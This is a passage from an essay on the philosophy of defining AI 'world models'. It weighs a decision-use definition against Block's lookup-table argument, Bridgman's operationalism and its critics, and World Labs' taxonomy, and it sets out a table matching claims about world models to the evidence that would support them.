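The philosopher Ned Block gave a more extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which argued against defining intelligence by behaviour. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation that fits within an hour. The number is finite because a person can type only so much in that time. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. It would pass any conversational test of that length, but Block argued that it had no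 intelligence of its own and that the intelligence in its replies belonged to the people who wrote them.

A similar table could cover the cup. Suppose there are four kinds of push, each with a definite result. A table listing the outcome of every series of ten pushes from one starting position needs 4¹⁰ entries, or about a million. If the entries are right, a planner that uses the table will choose as well as possible, so by the decision-use definition the table is a perfect world model for series of ten pushes from that position.

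The million-entry table is odd because it has no states, not because it is a table. If two series of pushes leave the cup in the same place, their continuations have separate entries, and nothing in the table connects them. An ordinary transition model can also be a table. If the cup can be in 50 states, a table with one row for each state and each of the four pushes has only 200 rows, and a planner can chain those rows to predict the result of a series of pushes of any length.

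Engineers can reply that nobody will build the larger table for a serious task. A table covering 20 pushes would need about a trillion entries, and one covering 133 would need about 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good defence of decision use as a test, because a test only has to work on systems we might encounter.

A definition has to work for imaginary systems too. Supporters can consistently accept the table as a world model for ten pushes. But then calling something a world model gives no reason to expect anything sensible at the eleventh push, which is usually what people want to know about.

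### Losing a world model overnight

The robot with the chute had the chances of its two bins reversed, which did no harm while both bins were padded. Suppose somebody removes the padding from one bin on Monday night, and on Tuesday the robot carries cups that it should drop down the chute. If a world model is whatever supports good decisions about clearing cups, the robot had one on Monday and lost it by Tuesday, though nobody changed its software.

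Ordinary descriptions can also depend on something outside the thing they describe. A woman becomes an aunt when her sister has a baby, and a key stops being the key to the front door when a locksmith changes the lock. A more famous example comes from physics. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) credited Einstein with showing that whether two events happen at the same time depends on the observer as well as the events. Simultaneity remained a useful idea, but a claim about it has to specify an observer.

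Yu and colleagues' decision contract is meant to make claims about world models specific in the same way. With a contract, Monday's claim was that the robot had a world model for clearing cups into two padded bins. That claim is still true on Tuesday, but it is no longer much use.

The contract removes the paradox but doesn't help explain what went wrong. The obvious explanation is that the robot's model already had the bins the wrong way round on Monday, when every decision it supported was fine. Predicting Tuesday's failure on Monday requires a way to describe what the model contains, separate from how well it currently supports its owner's decisions.

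Adding tasks to the contract would expose the error, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the set of acceptable models shrinks as tasks are added, until only the true one is left. The rival definitions are also relative, since somebody has to choose which features to look for inside a network, or how large a violation of physics to tolerate. Relativity is therefore a poor reason to reject decision use outright, though it does make decision use better suited to claims that a model is good enough for a job than to claims that it has captured how something works.

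### Whose success is it?

A planner's results depend on its goal and its search as well as its world model. Chu and colleagues call the world model descriptive, because it predicts what will happen, and the planner normative, because it picks what to do. If researchers treat the two as one, they can't tell whether a failure came from wrong predictions, a wrong goal or a poor search.

Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever the table is dry, and it pushes every full cup onto the floor. Its model correctly predicts that the table will be dry, so the bad decision is the fault of whoever wrote the reward.

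Credit can also go to the wrong component. Even if researchers try to fix this by giving competing models the same planner, the answer may depend on which planner they choose. Here are invented results for two models, showing how many cups out of 100 stay upright.

| | Planner that considers only familiar pushes | Planner that considers every push |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 50 |
| Model B | 75 | 90 |

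Model A is very accurate about familiar pushes but greatly overestimates how well unusual ones will turn out, and a wide search will find those unusual pushes. Model B is slightly less accurate about familiar pushes but reliable about the rest. Which model is better for decisions depends on how widely the search looks. MuZero's model resembles Model A because it works when the search stays close to familiar moves and fails when the search moves away from them.

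Ha and Schmidhuber's *Doom* experiment raises a similar problem. The same model trained either a controller that solved the task or one that did worse than random play, depending on how much randomness the researchers set. It seems more natural to say that the network was a flawed world model throughout, and that the researchers found a way to use it despite its flaws, than to say that it became a world model when they changed a setting. A definition that requires success would exclude a flawed world model that somebody uses badly.

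Supporters can respond by testing the model without a planner, which Yu and colleagues recommend at the middle levels of their ladder. For the top level, Yu and colleagues suggest holding the optimizer, data and computing budget constant and reporting the improvement over a baseline. With these measurements, researchers can usually tell where a failure came from.

They also change the definition so that it measures accuracy about interventions. A model passes the middle levels by correctly predicting what actions do. The decisions only determine which results to check, such as whether the coffee spills and not how the light falls on it. That is a sensible way to choose what a model must get right, but a model could predict those results accurately even if every planner that used it made bad decisions.

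### Bridgman's measuring rods

Defining a concept by a test has a history in physics. The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before. Existing gauges broke down, so he had to ask what a claim about such a pressure meant when no instrument could measure it. He concluded that a concept is "synonymous with a corresponding set of operations". Length, for example, is what people find by laying a measuring rod end to end along an object. Astronomers can't do that with the distance to the Moon, so they time a light signal instead. Bridgman thought the two methods strictly define two concepts, which can share a name for convenience as long as the methods agree wherever both apply.

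This became known as operationalism. Philosophers had mostly turned against it by the mid-twentieth century, and Hasok Chang's *Operationalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) collects their reasons. Several of those reasons apply directly to world models.

Donald Gillies pointed out that if a method of measurement defines a concept, it makes no sense to ask whether the method is valid. Yet researchers often ask whether planning tests are valid. WorldArena tested video models as planners on two robot tasks, adjusting a bottle and clicking a bell. It is reasonable to ask whether two such tasks are enough, but the question would be meaningless if "world model" simply meant a model that succeeds at them.

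Carl Hempel worried that operationalism would multiply concepts without end. In WorldArena, the model TesserAct was the worst of six planners on the bottle test and the best on the bell test. A strict follower of Bridgman would say these results are about two different things, a bottle model and a bell model. Most researchers would rather ask what TesserAct gets right about bells and wrong about bottles, which assumes that the two tests have something in common.

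"Decision" can be read too broadly or too narrowly, a problem Henry Margenau raised about "operation" in operationalism. If pencil-and-paper work counts as an operation, operationalism is trivial, and if only laboratory procedures count, it is too restrictive. Similarly, if betting on the next frame of a video counts as a decision, every good video predictor supports decisions. If only trials with robots count, GraphCast does not qualify, even if many farmers rely on its forecasts.

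A milder kind of operationalism avoids most of these problems. The psychologist Edward Tolman measured hunger in rats by the time since their last meal, without denying that hunger is also a feeling. According to the philosopher Uljana Feest, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists meant such definitions as temporary tools for stating what they would treat as a sign of hunger. By the 1950s they were using several independent measures of the same concept, so that they could find mistakes in each by comparing it with the others.

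The same article describes how this worked for temperature. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to compare kilns that were too hot for any thermometer. He measured how much small pieces of clay shrank, and when he converted his scale to Fahrenheit, one furnace came out at 21,877 degrees. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that the scale put the melting point of silver four and a half times higher than red heat. Anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that they melt soon after they glow bright red. Daniell could object because people already connected temperature with fires, fuel and melting metal. If shrinking clay had defined temperature in that range, he would have had no grounds to object.

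People expect a system with a world model to predict the effects of new actions, keep track of what is hidden, cope when the task changes and help a planner. Daniell's kind of objection can also be raised here whenever a system meets some of these expectations but not others, as with MuZero and the table of ten pushes. Decision use works well as a provisional definition in Tolman's sense, and for a robot it may deserve more weight than any other single sign. It fails as a definition in Bridgman's original sense, because researchers need to be able to say that a planning test gave the wrong result about a model.

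### Letting everyone keep the word

If no single test settles what a world model is, perhaps there are several kinds and nobody needs to choose between them. World Labs' essay *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (June 2026) takes this approach, using Fei-Fei Li's division of world models into renderers, simulators and planners. Each kind outputs a different part of the loop between an agent and its world.

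A renderer's output only has to look right. World Labs gives the example of a drone shot over a city whose buildings look flawless from above but fall apart if somebody tries to drive between them. A simulator has to supply shapes and physics that a person or a program can work with. The company's product, Marble, produces one form of a scene for viewing and another, made of solid surfaces, for a physics engine.

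World Labs uses "planner" for more than procedures that compare predicted outcomes. The term also covers models that turn a camera image and an instruction into robot movements, possibly without predicting the results. Such a model is a policy. Counting it as a world model settles by definition whether competent action requires a model of the world, a question that the theorem on general agents addresses with a mathematical proof.

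Beyond sorting the three kinds, the essay describes them as projections of one underlying understanding, with simulation as the most important. A model that really understood a cup on a table could draw it from any angle, predict what a push would do and plan how to pick it up. World Labs is building products of this kind, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The evidence is mixed. MuZero plans without being able to draw the game or describe its state, and some models that draw robots well are poor at planning for them.

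*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes a system that comes closer, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3. One network can generate video, predict the results of actions, or propose actions along with the resulting camera view. This doesn't establish whether the network uses the same knowledge for all three. Researchers could test this by training it to predict what happens when heavier cups are pushed, then checking whether the pushes it proposes also become more forceful.

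Yu and colleagues let people use the term "world model" broadly but require the evidence to match the claim. They distinguish six claims.

| Claim about the model | Evidence that would support it | Weaker evidence that people sometimes offer |
|---|---|---|
| It generates plausible futures | Realism, agreement with recordings, correct meaning, plausible physics | None, since these are the right measures |
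| It can evaluate policies | It ranks fixed policies as real trials do | Video quality or viewers' preferences |
| It can improve policies | Better real results on a fixed budget, and a check that the policy isn't exploiting the model | Video quality, or a single success rate |
| It can plan | Robots complete tasks by following its plans | Plans that look convincing |
| It produces useful training data | Learners do better with its data, on the same training budget | Attractive clips |
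| Its internal state captures how the world changes | Success in planning, probes for physical quantities, or tests of whether it merges and separates histories correctly | Good reconstructions, or simple probes alone |

Much of the dispute is about the phrase "world model" itself. If everyone stopped using it, a film studio and a robotics company would have nothing to argue about. The studio could say that its generator makes convincing scenes, the robotics company could say that its model ranks policies correctly, and both could be right. The table would settle this part of the dispute.

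Other disagreements would continue under new names. Researchers would still differ about whether a generator trained on enough video will come to predict the effects of actions it has rarely seen. Pluralism can't settle this, because it is a question about what training does. They would also differ about the last row of the table, where any one of planning, probes, or tests on histories can supply the evidence. A complete table of pushes would do well in planning and treat histories correctly up to its maximum length, but it would have no internal state for a probe to find. The orbit model had a readable record of the force on a planet, but researchers still dispute whether it had learned the law of gravity. Yu and colleagues' rule requires evidence that fits the claim, but for this row, the people who disagree about world models also disagree about which evidence fits.
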